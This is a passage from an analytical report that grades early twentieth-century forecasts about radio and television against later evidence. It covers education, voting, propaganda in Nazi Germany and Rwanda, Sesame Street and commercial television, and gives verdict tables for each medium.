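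To explain wireless power, Marconi imagined Niagara Falls sending out 150 million horsepower, of which New York State would use 60 million and have 80 million left to sell. Those two figures add up to only 140 million, and the river could never have supplied more than several million. A radio set needs only a faint signal because a battery or the mains powers it, but a factory would have to run on the transmitted energy itself. Broadcast waves spread so widely that almost none of that energy reaches any one receiver. Two generations later, homes and factories still took their power from wires. This claim also scores "not delivered", and so does the freedom from economic burdens that Marconi expected to follow.

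He thought wireless power would put railways, ships, mills and telegraphs into public ownership, so that nobody could use energy for "selfish ends". Britain and several other countries did nationalise railways and power companies in the 1940s, but that was after a depression and a world war, and wireless had little to do with it. This claim is therefore also "not delivered".

Marconi's forecast about the price of messages was more accurate. A word sent by Atlantic cable cost 25 cents. He thought he could send one by wireless for two or three cents, and that the cables would become useless. Elon University's *1890s*, a timeline of radio, quotes Sir John Wolfe-Barry telling a cable company's shareholders in 1907 that wireless was not a serious competitor. Both men had money at stake, and both were partly wrong. In the late 1920s Marconi's short-wave stations took so much business from the cables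 that the British government arranged a merger, yet undersea cables now carry nearly all data between continents. The forecast of cheap messages counts as "delivered late or in part". The editor of a later reprint of the interview judged virtually all its predictions wrong, which is slightly too harsh.

A *New York Times* review of 1899 had predicted, more modestly, that wireless would put all nations "upon terms of intimacy". The claim cannot be scored because nobody can measure intimacy among all nations, but one local study points the other way. Economists found that after the Yugoslav wars, Croats in villages that could pick up Serbian radio, which was meant for Serbs, were more likely to vote for extreme nationalist parties. Ethnically offensive graffiti were also more common in those villages.

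### A university of the air

Marconi was thinking mainly of messages from one station to another. Broadcasting to the public grew quickly after 1920, when a station on the roof of a Westinghouse factory in Pittsburgh announced the result of the presidential election. According to Smith's *Radio* (2014), the number of licensed American stations rose from five in 1921 to 500 by 1924.

Many people expected these stations to teach. By December 1926 the idea of a "University of the Air" was familiar enough for the trade magazine Radio Broadcast to mock it. Its satire, *Educate the Masses* (1926), lists the enthusiasts' promises: textbooks would disappear within a few years, people on ranches and mountain tops would no longer be isolated, and listeners would learn to appreciate good things in the arts. A satire is weak evidence of what any one person forecast, but it shows which promises readers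 would recognise. The writer then listened for an hour, taking notes on stamp collecting and tropical plants, and came away confused. Listeners had nothing to look at and could easily mishear a word they had never seen in print, such as hearing "conquering" as "conk herring".

In *Radio: The Assistant Teacher* (1932), Benjamin Darrow, who founded the Ohio School of the Air, made the case for using radio to bring the world to the classroom and give every school the finest teachers. Few American schools used it much. Larry Cuban's *Teachers and Machines* (1986) cites a 1941 survey in which half of the Ohio principals who explained the lack of use said they had no receiver.

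Most of the educational stations closed. American educational institutions obtained 202 broadcasting licences between 1921 and 1936 but held only 38 at the start of 1937, by S. E. Frost's count in *Education's Own Stations* (1937). Some colleges had treated the station as an experiment and lost interest, and the Depression cut the budgets of others. Regulation also hurt them. In 1928 the new Federal Radio Commission moved most stations to different frequencies to reduce interference, and it preferred well-equipped stations with programmes for a general audience, which were usually commercial. Many colleges got low power or daytime hours, when working adults could not listen, and had to pay for lawyers and engineers to defend even those.

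Advertising gave the commercial stations the money to take over the vacant hours. Sponsors wanted the largest audience for the airtime they bought, and Elon University notes that entertainment came to crowd out educational and governmental programmes. In 1934 the Senate rejected a proposal to reserve a quarter of all channels for non-profit stations. Regulators set aside part of the FM band for education in 1945, but public broadcasting received substantial federal money only after 1967.

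Britain instead chose to have a single broadcaster from 1922, the BBC, which was funded by an annual fee from owners of receivers and carried no advertising. Its first director, John Reith, made education a main part of its work, and it began regular broadcasts to schools in 1924. These lasted for decades, which shows that a public system could keep educational radio on the air. It is much harder to establish whether British listeners learned more than American ones, because the two countries differed in many other ways. Many British listeners also tuned to Radio Luxembourg on Sundays for dance music and comedy, which suggests that American sponsors had not misjudged what audiences wanted.

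The enthusiasts of the 1920s rarely said that their forecasts depended on protecting educational stations. "Condition not met" is therefore generally the wrong score for the American forecasts, even though the United States never protected those stations when it mattered. The forecast that textbooks would disappear scores "not delivered". The promise of better taste cannot be scored, because it included no standard for measuring taste. Darrow's hope scores "delivered late or in part", mainly because of British school broadcasts and some much later projects in poorer countries.

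The forecast about rural isolation is a closer call, but "delivered late or in part" seems right. Strömberg (1999), in *Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending*, reports that in the early 1930s the share of households with a radio ranged from 63 per cent in New Jersey to 5 per cent in Mississippi, so many isolated people were among the last to get radio. Nationally, the share rose from about 40 per cent in 1930 to 83 per cent in 1940, partly because power lines reached more farms. By the late 1930s radio was the main source of information for rural listeners who had trouble getting a daily newspaper. Farm families could hear a speech or a concert at the same moment as people in New York, but they still lived just as far from neighbours and doctors.

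### Voters and relief money

In 1922 *Radio Broadcast* predicted that government would become "a living thing to its citizens". Others hoped for a national town meeting on the air and a well-informed electorate. The magazine's prediction is too vague to score, but economists have tested a closely related question: whether politicians treated people with radios better.

In *Radio's Impact on Public Spending*, Strömberg (2004) examined a relief programme that spent $3.6 billion between 1933 and 1935 and at its peak supported about 16 per cent of Americans. State governors decided how much each county received. In his model, the votes a governor can win by promising a county more money depend on how many residents hear the promise, how many of them vote, and how many are close to undecided. Radio increases the number who hear the promise and perhaps the number who vote.

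The 1999 draft gives the size of the effect across roughly 3,000 counties. When the share of households with a radio rose by one percentage point, relief spending rose by 0.62 per cent:

0.55 (more voters hear the promise) + 0.11 × 0.59 (more people vote, and governors spend more where they do) ≈ 0.62

A county one standard deviation above the average in radio ownership received about 11 per cent more relief. But counties where more people chose to buy radios may also have differed in other ways that attracted money. Richer counties, for example, had more radios, but they received less relief, and the estimated effect of radio became more precise when Strömberg accounted for income and wealth. The study still handles this problem less well than later ones that use differences in radio reception caused by hills and distance from transmitters.

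In the model, each state has a fixed budget, so the extra money radio brought to some counties came from counties where few people owned sets. Listeners gained political influence, but this did not obviously improve government as a whole.

Radio did become central to how Americans followed politics. In a 1940 survey, 52 per cent named it as their main source of information about the presidential campaign, compared with 38 per cent for newspapers. Voters also acted on what they heard. Pedemonte (2020), in *Fireside Chats*, found that spending on durable goods rose more in cities with greater exposure to a 1935 talk by Franklin Roosevelt on new social policies. Smith concludes that radio produced neither a nation of "anesthetized drones" nor a new age of engaged citizens. The forecast of a better-informed electorate therefore counts as "delivered late or in part".

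Some historians credit radio with a stronger sense of national belonging, but nobody knows how much of it roads, films and a world war would have produced anyway, so the claim that radio would unite the nation cannot be judged right or wrong. If radio did unite the nation for a time, the effect depended on rules and on having few networks. American regulators once required stations to cover controversial issues fairly. Pienkny reports that the number of talk stations nearly quintupled in the decade after regulators dropped this rule in 1987, and conservative hosts accounted for almost all of the growth.

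### Germany before and after January 1933

The clearest evidence on radio and politics comes from Germany, because control of the stations changed while the transmitters and listeners stayed much the same. Adena, Enikolopov and three colleagues compared places that received a strong signal with places that did not. They used local records of radio subscriptions to check that people within range listened more.

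Until the end of 1932 the Weimar government supervised broadcasting, and political news had an anti-Nazi slant. In those years the Nazi party won fewer votes where radio reached more people. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and his government took over the stations. By the election of 5 March, pro-Nazi broadcasts had reversed the effect. Radio then helped the party recruit members, and later it led ordinary Germans to commit more antisemitic acts and denounce more Jews to the authorities.

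Someone who studied German radio only up to 1932 could have correctly concluded, from good data, that it protected democracy, but that finding would have been useless as a forecast. Public control was not a sufficient safeguard either. Germany, like Britain, had kept radio largely out of commercial hands, but German radio already answered to the government, so the next government could easily take it over. The BBC had some independence from ministers, which German radio lacked.

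The response also depended on the audience. Antisemitic broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired where there had been little. This limits how much the controller of a medium can do, but it did not protect Jews in the places where antisemitism was already established.

Radio may also have helped dictators in ways that had little to do with persuasion. *Radio and Repression in Stalin's Soviet Union*, by Gehlbach, presents a working paper in which Sultan Mehmood, Yaroslav Prokhorskoy and Hans-Joachim Voth used county records from 1920 to 1940. Where the radio signal was one standard deviation stronger, the police made about 40 per cent more arrests, and the share of prisoners executed was about 20 per cent higher.

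### Father Coughlin changes sides

American radio was private and competitive, but a single speaker could still change how people voted. Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, had about 30 million weekly listeners in the 1930s. In 1933 he supported Roosevelt, and about two-thirds of his references to the president in his broadcasts were favourable and none were hostile. By 1936 almost 80 per cent were hostile and none were favourable.

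Wang (2021), in *Media, pulpit, and populist persuasion*, used this reversal and differences in terrain to isolate Coughlin's influence. Wang calculated how strong Coughlin's signal would have been in each county over flat, open ground, then compared counties where the actual signal differed only because of hills. Where the actual signal was one standard deviation stronger, Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote was 2.4 percentage points lower. Stations that did not carry Coughlin had no such effect, so radio in general does not explain the result.

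A poll allows a rough estimate of how many listeners changed their vote. A signal one standard deviation stronger raised the share of people who listened regularly by 12.1 percentage points, and Wang estimated that Roosevelt would have won 70.7 per cent of the vote without Coughlin:

persuasion rate = 2.4 ÷ (12.1 × 0.707) ≈ 28 per cent

This number is large and uncertain. Roosevelt won 58.4 per cent in these counties, and it is hard to believe that one priest cost him 12 points. Yet a lower estimate of Roosevelt's vote without Coughlin would make the persuasion rate even higher. The main result is more robust than this calculation. Coughlin later turned to open antisemitism, and places with more exposure to his broadcasts were more likely to have a branch of the pro-Nazi German-American Bund and bought fewer war bonds.

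### RTLM and the Rwandan genocide

In April 1994 extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority seized the government and organised the killing of the Tutsi minority. At least 500,000 Tutsis had died by late July. Throughout these months a popular station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), called for their extermination and made clear that killers would go unpunished.

In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used differences in radio reception caused by Rwanda's hills to estimate how much RTLM added to the violence. He measured participation by the number of people prosecuted in each village, about 509,000 in all. Participation was 12 to 13 per cent higher where radio coverage was one standard deviation greater, and a second station that did not call for genocide had no effect. He attributes about 51,000 perpetrators nationwide, or 10 per cent, to RTLM. Among organised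 militias, the broadcasts added 6,000 participants in villages that could hear them and another 16,000 as the effect spread to neighbouring villages.

Danning (2018) disputes this result in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, arguing that reception at home is a poor guide to who listened. Rwandans listened in bars and at neighbours' houses, and many farmed high slopes where the signal was better than in the valleys. One militia member listened to a radio on the roof of his shop, then climbed down to tell people what he had heard. The census found radios in 34 per cent of households, while the reception map covered under 20 per cent of the population.

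Crude measurement of this kind more often hides an effect than creates one, so it does not by itself refute the estimate. Danning's other test is more damaging, because the statistical model predicted participation in villages that were not used to fit it just as well after he removed radio reception from it. He worked for a free-speech organisation, which has an interest in the answer. The political scientist Scott Straus had also interviewed 210 perpetrators and found that local people had recruited most of them face to face.

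Sociologists re-examined the question in 2024 with better data on coverage and participation. They found that violence was more likely to start immediately in areas that received RTLM, but found no significant link between coverage and how many people took part. The station probably caused killings to start earlier in some places, and the figure of 51,000 is one disputed estimate.

### Radio lessons and health campaigns after 1970

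Some of the promised benefits did arrive, decades late, when people designed programmes for a specific purpose and tested them. In Nicaragua in the 1970s, researchers randomly assigned first-grade classes to receive daily mathematics lessons by radio, new textbooks or neither. Dean Jamison, Barbara Searle and colleagues reported in *Improving Elementary Mathematics Education in Nicaragua* (1981) that the radio lessons raised test scores by about one and a half standard deviations and the textbooks by about a third of one. Unlike a boy listening alone in a cabin with headphones, these children had a teacher in the room and had to answer aloud and write as they listened.

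Burkina Faso, where many people rely on local stations, has had two large randomised trials of radio campaigns. In the first, seven of 14 areas heard nearly three years of short spots and dramas that urged parents to get sick children treated. Sophie Sarrassat and colleagues found in *Effect of a mass radio campaign on family behaviours and child survival in Burkina Faso* (2018) that clinic visits by children under five rose by 35 per cent in the first year and by less in later years. They could not detect an effect on child deaths, which were falling in both groups.

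The second trial concerned contraception. In *The Media or the Message?* (2021), Rachel Glennerster, Joanna Murray and Victor Pouliquen report that eight of 16 local stations, chosen at random, broadcast a family planning campaign for two and a half years. Use of modern contraceptives rose by 5.9 percentage points in those areas. The researchers also gave radios to about 1,500 women who had none. In areas without the campaign, women who received a radio became less likely to use contraception, by 5.2 points, and held more conservative views about gender. A radio thus had opposite effects depending on what the local station broadcast, as in Germany, but this time researchers had assigned both the radios and the campaign at random.

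Local news can help too. In *Local Radio on Tanzanian Public Opinion*, Green, Groves and colleagues (2023) compared villages just inside and just outside a station's range. Villagers who could receive the station were more interested in politics and knew more about it, roughly as the optimists of the 1920s had hoped. Their attitudes on gender differed in only some respects.

### Verdicts on the radio forecasts

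| Claim | Forecaster | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nations would be on intimate terms | *New York Times*, 1899 | No adequate measure exists | Cannot be scored |
| War would become impossible | Marconi, 1912 | Two world wars, with wireless in use by all sides | Not delivered |
| Wireless power would lift economic burdens within two generations | Marconi, 1912 | Homes and factories still use wires | Not delivered |
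| Industry would pass into public ownership | Marconi, 1912 | Some countries nationalised industries for other reasons | Not delivered |
| Long-distance messages would be far cheaper | Marconi, 1912 | Short-wave radio undercut the cables in the late 1920s | Delivered late or in part |
| Government would be "a living thing" | *Radio Broadcast*, 1922 | Governors favoured counties with more radios, but the claim is too vague | Cannot be scored |
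| Radio would replace textbooks | Enthusiasts, by 1926 | Most American educational stations closed | Not delivered |
| Listeners would gain better taste in the arts | Enthusiasts, by 1926 | Entertainment dominated, and nobody defined the standard | Cannot be scored |
| Rural isolation would end | Enthusiasts, by 1926 | Many farm families got radios in the 1930s or later | Delivered late or in part |
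| Every school would have the finest teachers | Darrow, 1932 | British school broadcasts lasted, and radio lessons worked in Nicaragua | Delivered late or in part |
| Radio would unite the nation | Various, 1920s and 1930s | Historians see some effect but cannot separate it from other causes | Cannot be scored |
| Voters would be better informed | Various, 1920s and 1930s | Radio informed many voters and misled others | Delivered late or in part |

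## Television from the 1930s and the promise of education for all

Radio lessons could not show listeners anything. In April 1935 the American magazine *Short Wave Craft* argued that television would solve this problem, because subjects such as geometry need diagrams. It promised "lectures of every conceivable kind" in people's homes once practical television arrived, "possibly a year or two off". Smithsonian Magazine's *Predictions for Educational TV in the 1930s* reprints the passage and describes an earlier attempt. In 1933 the University of Iowa announced weekly illustrated lectures, with the picture on its television station and the sound on its radio station. Only a few experimenters could have watched them, and most had probably built their own sets.

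Lectures did reach the home, but much later than the magazine predicted. New York University began teaching a course for credit on a CBS station in 1957, and Britain's Open University used BBC broadcasts from 1971. Both reached only a small part of the public, so the forecast counts as "delivered late or in part".

Walter Dill Scott, the president of Northwestern University, had made a bolder forecast in 1934. Open Culture's *The President of Northwestern University Predicts Online Learning … in 1934!* quotes a magazine's summary of it. He predicted that within 25 years, staff and students would commute by air to a university surrounded by airports and hangars. Courses would run largely by "radio and pictures", and facsimile machines and television would let scholars use distant libraries.

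By 1959 American campuses had far more students than in 1934, and nearly all of them still went to class in person. Both of Scott's claims score "not delivered", because online courses for students and remote databases for researchers came about forty years after his date, through a different technology. Open Culture is too generous in citing them as evidence that he came close.

### Sarnoff's promises and White's warning

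David Sarnoff, the president of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), had more at stake than Scott. RCA made television sets, owned the broadcaster NBC and had spent over $10 million on developing television. At the New York World's Fair in April 1939, Sarnoff called television an art that "shines like a torch of hope in a troubled world" (The Film Daily, 1939). That claim is too vague to score, but he was more specific in an article that July, which RCA reprinted with his other statements in his *Pioneering in Television* (1946).

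He expected the best teachers in the country to lecture to millions of children at once. He thought Americans might attain the highest general level of culture "of any people in the history of the world", partly because radio had already taught them to like opera and symphonies. Advertisers would not need more "sales talk", since they could show the product and add a very short message. He expected television's ultimate contribution to be unifying the life of the nation. In 1931 he had also hoped for a finer understanding between all peoples, though he qualified this with "perhaps".

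The claim about advertising was wrong. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2018) cites a 2010 survey in which Americans spent about 22 per cent of their viewing time on advertisements, more than on news. The claims about culture, national unity and understanding between peoples cannot be scored because Sarnoff gave no measure for them.

Sarnoff also saw risks, writing that a candidate's looks and showmanship would count for more on television and that pictures would make propaganda more powerful. But RCA's foreword to the 1946 collection declared prematurely that his prophecies "have become realities". Gentzkow (2006) reports in *Television and Voter Turnout* that fewer than 20,000 sets had been in use during the war. By 1960, 87 per cent of American households had a television, and the set was on for an average of five and a half hours a day.

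The essayist E. B. White, who had no product to sell, called television the test of the modern world in *Harper's Magazine* in October 1938. He predicted that it would prove either an "unbearable disturbance of the general peace" or "a saving radiance in the sky", and worried that faces on a screen would come to seem more real than the people in the room. His forecast cannot be scored because it allows for both outcomes, and it could only have failed if television had turned out not to matter much. Still, he raised the question of whether the same machine might do great good or great harm depending on how people used it, which Sarnoff mostly passed over.

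### Television in the classroom

In 1952 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, reserved 242 television channels for non-commercial stations. Educational radio had never had such protection on the main AM band. But the decision included no funding, and within a year it was clear that there was too little money to make programmes for the channels.

From the mid-1950s, when the baby boom had left many districts short of teachers, the Ford Foundation and its Fund for the Advancement of Education provided much of the money for large trials of television in schools. Supporters expected one excellent teacher on the screen to serve dozens of classrooms, so that schools could manage with fewer staff. Washington County in Maryland wired its schools to a central studio. From 1961 a project in the Midwest broadcast lessons to six states from an aeroplane circling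 over Indiana.

Pupils learned about as much from televised lessons as from a teacher in the room. In *Learning from Television* (1967), Godwin Chu and Wilbur Schramm reviewed 421 comparisons of televised and conventional classes. Of these, 308 showed no significant difference, 63 favored the televised classes, and 50 favored the conventional ones. This supported the foundation's plan, since an equally good lesson that reaches many more pupils should be cheaper.

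Schools nevertheless made little use of television. Cuban, whose history also covers radio in schools, found that most teachers treated it as an occasional supplement. Broadcasts came at fixed times, administrators had often chosen the system without asking teachers, and a class still needed an adult to keep order and answer questions. American schools dealt with the teacher shortage by hiring more teachers. The forecast that television would relieve the shortage is rated "not delivered", even though the forecasters were right about learning.

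Televised teaching did much better where the alternative was no school. Since 1968 Mexico has run secondary schools, mostly in rural areas, where pupils watch televised lessons and one teacher helps with every subject. Laia Navarro-Sola estimated in *Secondary Schools with Televised Lessons* (2021) that each extra year of education people got because of these schools raised their income by about 18 per cent. Sarnoff's forecast about the best teachers therefore counts as "delivered late or in part".

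Most television was not educational. In May 1961 Newton Minow, the new chairman of the FCC, told broadcasters that if they watched one of their own stations for a whole day they would see "a vast wasteland". He also said that when television was good, nothing was better. His speech was an early official verdict on the promise of higher culture, but he was judging the programmes and had no evidence of their effect on viewers. His more lasting contribution may have been his support for a 1962 law that required new sets to receive ultra-high-frequency (UHF) channels, where most educational stations were.

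### Two-way cable

Cable seemed to offer something better than broadcast television, because it could carry many more channels and could also send signals back from the home. In *The Wired Nation*, a 1970 article that became a book in 1972, the journalist Ralph Lee Smith described homes that would use cable to reach libraries, shops, banks, schools and public services. He compared the network to the interstate highways, which the federal government had heavily subsidised, and called for a similar national commitment.

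Private companies, rather than the government, built the cable systems, mainly to sell entertainment. In Columbus, Ohio, a service called QUBE let viewers vote and answer quizzes by pressing buttons from 1977, but its owner lost money and gave up most of the interactive programming in 1984. A smaller public trial in Reading, Pennsylvania, went better. Older residents there used two-way cable to make programmes for one another and to question city officials.

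Smith's forecast scores "condition not met", though the judgment is close. People now do nearly everything on the list, often over a cable company's wires, but they do it through the internet, and this did not require a subsidy as large as the one for highways.

The Sloan Commission on Cable Communications, a private panel of prominent citizens, published *On the Cable* in 1971. The commission expected 40 to 60 per cent of American homes to have cable by the end of the decade, but only about a fifth did. It also predicted that a "television of abundance" would serve audiences and communities the three big networks ignored. Cable eventually brought channels in many languages, local access channels and, from 1979, live coverage of the House of Representatives. That promise counts as "delivered late or in part", though having more channels also made it easier for viewers to avoid anything educational.

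### What television did to children's learning

The best evidence on early American television exists because the FCC stopped issuing licences from 1948 to 1952 while it sorted out interference between stations. As a result, some cities got television years after others. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007), in *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, used the delay to study more than 300,000 pupils who took tests in 1965. Within each area, they compared pupils who were young children when television arrived with older pupils who had already started school.

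Each extra year of television before school raised average test scores in adolescence by about 0.02 standard deviations, which is close to nothing. More usefully, the data rule out harm of more than about 0.03 standard deviations a year. The television Minow called a wasteland does not seem to have damaged the minds of the preschool children who watched it. The effects were better for children whose mothers had not finished high school and for those who spoke another language at home.

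*Sesame Street*, which began in November 1969, was an attempt to do better than no harm. Its proposal of 1967 set out to foster "intellectual and cultural development in preschoolers", especially poor ones, and the Ford Foundation was among its funders. The first randomised trial failed because so many children in the control group watched the show anyway. In the second year, researchers went to two cities where poor families could not receive it, and gave some of them cable or a UHF converter. Kearney and Levine (2016), in *Early Childhood Education by MOOC*, worked out the size of the effect on a vocabulary test with a standard deviation of 15 points. The children who got access gained 1.7 points and the others lost 3.7:

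(1.7 + 3.7) ÷ 15 = 0.36 standard deviations

That is roughly an extra year of learning, though the researchers had also encouraged the families to watch, which may have helped by itself.

Kearney and Levine then studied the whole country. In 1969 only 54 per cent of homes with television could receive UHF, so a child's chance of seeing the show depended heavily on whether the local station was on UHF or VHF. About 83 per cent of people in counties with strong reception could get it, compared with 55 per cent elsewhere. They estimated that a 30-point rise in coverage increased the share of children in the right school grade for their age by 3.2 percentage points. About 20 per cent of children were behind, so this would reduce their number by 16 per cent. The gains were largest for boys and in poorer counties.

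This report rates *Sesame Street*'s stated aim as "delivered". But in their working paper, Kearney and Levine found no sign that children with better access to the show went further in school, and the estimated effects on later jobs and wages were small. The published version, *Early Childhood Education by Television* (2019), also reports better school performance and imprecise long-term results.

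Studies of commercial television in Europe suggest the opposite. In Italy, Silvio Berlusconi's Mediaset network grew in the early 1980s by buying local stations, and by 1985 about half the population could receive it well. Light entertainment and films filled 90 per cent of its airtime, while the state broadcaster RAI devoted 56 per cent of its airtime to news and education. Durante and colleagues compared towns whose reception differed because of terrain, much as the studies of radio did.

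Among people who were under ten in 1985, a signal one standard deviation stronger lowered adult numeracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation and literacy by about a fifth. These effects are large, but they come from a survey of only 4,598 adults of all ages, and the literacy estimate is barely distinguishable from zero. Military records on 1.36 million conscripts are more reliable and show a much smaller fall, of 0.02 to 0.05 points on an intelligence scale from 1 to 7. The damage was mainly at the bottom of the scale. The share of young men exempted for very low scores, which averaged 2.4 per cent, rose by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

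Norway ended its state television monopoly in December 1981 and let companies bring in foreign commercial channels by cable. In *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion*, Hernæs, Markussen and Røed (2017) compared young people born between 1974 and 1987 in places that got cable at different times. Markussen reported in a column for the newspaper Dagens Næringsliv, *«Idiotboksen»* ("the idiot box"), that each year of access lowered boys' scores on the military's ability test by 0.08 IQ points and their chance of finishing upper secondary school by 0.3 percentage points. Girls did not take the test, and their completion rate did not change.

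Markussen points out that the effect is sizeable if it lasts through eighteen years of childhood. Multiplying the yearly effect by eighteen gives 1.4 IQ points and 5.4 percentage points. But the oldest people in the study were at least seven when cable became legal, so the eighteen-year figures are largely extrapolated.

### Why the studies disagree

The two studies disagree less than they appear to, and both could be right even if television had the same effect in both countries. On a scale with a standard deviation of 15, the Norwegian loss is about 0.005 standard deviations a year, which is far too small for Gentzkow and Shapiro to rule out. The American study also covers only the preschool years, while the Norwegian one runs to age 17.

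It probably did not have the same effect, and a simple formula shows why:

effect on learning = hours watched × (learning per hour from the programme − learning per hour from the activity it replaced)

How a television programme affects a child's learning depends on what the child would otherwise have been doing, as well as on how good the programme is. In 1959 researchers compared two similar towns in western Canada, only one of which had television. First-grade children in the town with television watched for an hour and 40 minutes a day. Compared with first-graders in the other town, they spent 35 fewer minutes on radio, 33 on play, 20 on reading and films, and 13 on sleep, which accounts for all of that time. Much of what American children gave up for television in the 1950s was therefore not schoolwork or books.

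Television's effect on education may depend on both what it shows and what it replaces. Educators designed *Sesame Street*, and it replaced little preschool, since in 1970 only 9 per cent of American three-year-olds and 19 per cent of four-year-olds attended. In Norway, cable added 10 to 20 minutes of viewing a day, all of it light entertainment, some of which replaced educational programmes. Boys with cable also read less and became less likely to finish school, while girls with the same channels did neither. This difference between boys and girls is the best evidence for the explanation.

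The formula is easier to apply after a study than before one. Few people in 1939 could have said what children would watch, let alone what they would stop doing, so even a forecaster who knew the formula could not have used it to predict television's effect on them.

### Voters

Broadcasters promised political benefits too. In 1960 Sig Mickelson, the head of CBS News, foresaw an "infinite broadening of the democratic process" that would give all Americans a clearer understanding of the issues. Two years later Frank Stanton, the president of CBS, described a "direct and sensitive link between Washington and the people".

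Gentzkow also used the uneven arrival of television to test its effect on voting, again by comparing counties, 3,081 in all. In congressional elections between presidential ones, turnout fell by 2 per cent per decade after television arrived, enough to explain half of the decline in such elections since the 1950s. The estimated effect in presidential years was smaller and could have been zero.

The likely reason is that viewers gave up newspapers and radio, which covered local politics better. In a 1952 survey of 1,899 citizens, people in counties with television were less able to name the candidates, particularly those for Congress. Turnout also fell more where a station's area contained many congressional districts, which left the station little time for any one race. Mickelson's forecast scores "not delivered", and Stanton's link is too vague to score.

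Television at first had the opposite effect in Norway, where state television increased turnout as it spread in the 1960s and 1970s, according to *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout* (2016). *How public broadcasters influence voting behaviour* (2017), a summary from the Norwegian business school BI, contrasts this with the United States. *The impact of commercial television on turnout and public policy* (Ellingsen and Hernæs, 2018) found that commercial cable later lowered turnout in municipal elections and that people with access to it came across less political information. The two Norwegian studies cover different decades, but they make it hard to argue that television as such either helps or harms democracy.

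In Italy, early access to Berlusconi's Mediaset channels did not reduce turnout, but it added about one percentage point to his party's vote in 1994, and the effect lasted until 2008. The effect was strongest among people who were under ten or over 54 in 1985, the groups that watched most. People who had early access as children were later less interested in politics and less likely to belong to associations. In 2013, towns with early access voted more for the Five Star Movement, a new populist party with a different ideology, which suggests that the entertainment had not simply made people loyal to Berlusconi.

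Mediaset had no news programmes until 1991, by which time nearly every town could receive it, so the towns that got it early had received almost only extra years of entertainment and films. News still played a part among older viewers, because people who had been 55 or over in 1985 became more likely to watch Mediaset's newscasts, which favoured Berlusconi. Durante and colleagues found no clear shift like this among people who had been children, so the entertainment itself seems to have influenced them. Forecasters in the 1930s do not seem to have considered that entertainment programmes could affect elections.

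### Benefits few people forecast

Some of television's largest social benefits also came from entertainment. In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea studied the Brazilian network Globo, whose soap operas usually showed small families. Of the leading female characters under 50, 72 per cent had no children. As the network spread from the 1960s to the 1990s, women in areas that received it became about 5 per cent less likely to give birth in a given year. The effect was stronger among poorer women. Parents there were also more likely to name their children after characters, which supports the idea that the programmes themselves influenced viewers.

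Brazil's fertility rate fell from about six children per woman in 1960 to just over two in 2000, so the soap operas account for only a small part of the change. The estimate also relies on a standard method of comparing areas that got the technology early with areas that got it late, which statisticians have since criticised. Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that this method can mislead when an effect grows over time, because it partly uses areas that already have the technology as the baseline for those that get it later. The same caution applies to Gentzkow's estimate of turnout.

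Robert Jensen and Emily Oster's *The Power of TV* (2009) followed 180 Indian villages from 2001 to 2003. In the 21 villages that gained cable during the study, women became less likely to say it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife and less likely to prefer sons. They also reported more say in household decisions, and fertility fell. Some of the changes in attitude were as large as those associated with five more years of education.

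The study found large changes within a year or two in only 21 villages, which is reason for some doubt. Women who watched urban characters on television may have learned which answers an interviewer wanted to hear. Jensen and Oster raised this problem and pointed to fertility and girls' school enrolment, which are harder to fake. Vegard Iversen and Richard Palmer-Jones re-examined the data in 2014 and questioned how the study had measured women's autonomy and how much its results revealed about how television caused the changes. Jensen and Oster defended their findings. The direction of the effect seems more certain than its size.

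In 1975 and 1976 the Indian government used a satellite to broadcast television lessons on farming, health and family planning to about 2,400 villages. Planners expected the lessons to change family life, but commercial television drama may have changed it more a generation later.

Researchers can also be too quick to credit an unplanned benefit. Kearney and Levine had earlier found that *16 and Pregnant*, an MTV series about teenage mothers, greatly reduced teenage births. In the American Economic Association's *Learning from Sesame Street* (2019), Kearney remarked that MTV had not set out to do anything socially useful. But David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner argued that births had been falling at different rates in different places before the show began, and that the result no longer held when they accounted for this.

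Kearney also strongly doubted that any single programme could now match the effect of *Sesame Street*, because none has so large a share of the audience. Shares are smaller partly because of the abundance of channels that the Sloan Commission wanted.

### Verdicts on the television forecasts

| Claim | Forecaster | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peoples would understand one another better | Sarnoff, 1931 | No adequate measure exists | Cannot be scored |
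| Teaching by radio and pictures would largely replace the campus by 1959 | Scott, 1934 | Campuses grew | Not delivered |
| Facsimile and television would open distant libraries to scholars | Scott, 1934 | The internet did this decades later | Not delivered |
| Lectures of every kind would reach the home | *Short Wave Craft*, 1935 | Broadcast courses reached small audiences from the 1950s | Delivered late or in part |
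| Television would be a disturbance or a "saving radiance" | White, 1938 | The forecast allowed for both | Cannot be scored |
| The best teachers would reach millions of children | Sarnoff, 1939 | American schools used television little, but Mexico built schools around it | Delivered late or in part |
| Americans might reach the highest culture in history | Sarnoff, 1939 | Nobody defined the standard | Cannot be scored |
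| Advertisers would not need more "sales talk" | Sarnoff, 1939 | Advertisements took over a fifth of viewing time by 2010 | Not delivered |
| Television would unify the nation | Sarnoff, 1939 | Nobody can separate its effect from other causes | Cannot be scored |
| Classroom television would relieve the teacher shortage | Ford Foundation's supporters, 1950s | Pupils learned equally well, but schools hired more teachers | Not delivered |
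| Americans would understand political issues better | Mickelson, 1960 | Voters knew less about local candidates, and turnout fell | Not delivered |
| Television would link Washington and the people | Stanton, 1962 | The claim is too vague | Cannot be scored |
| *Sesame Street* would develop preschool children's minds | Its proposal, 1967 | Vocabulary improved and fewer children fell behind | Delivered |
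| Two-way cable would bring libraries and services into the home | Smith, 1970 | The government made no national commitment | Condition not met |
| Many channels would serve neglected audiences | Sloan Commission, 1971 | Cable spread more slowly than expected and carried mostly entertainment | Delivered late or in part |

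## Systematic studies of forecast accuracy from 1976 on

To measure how often forecasters are right, researchers have to collect forecasts by a fixed rule that doesn't favour striking ones over dull ones, then count how many came true.

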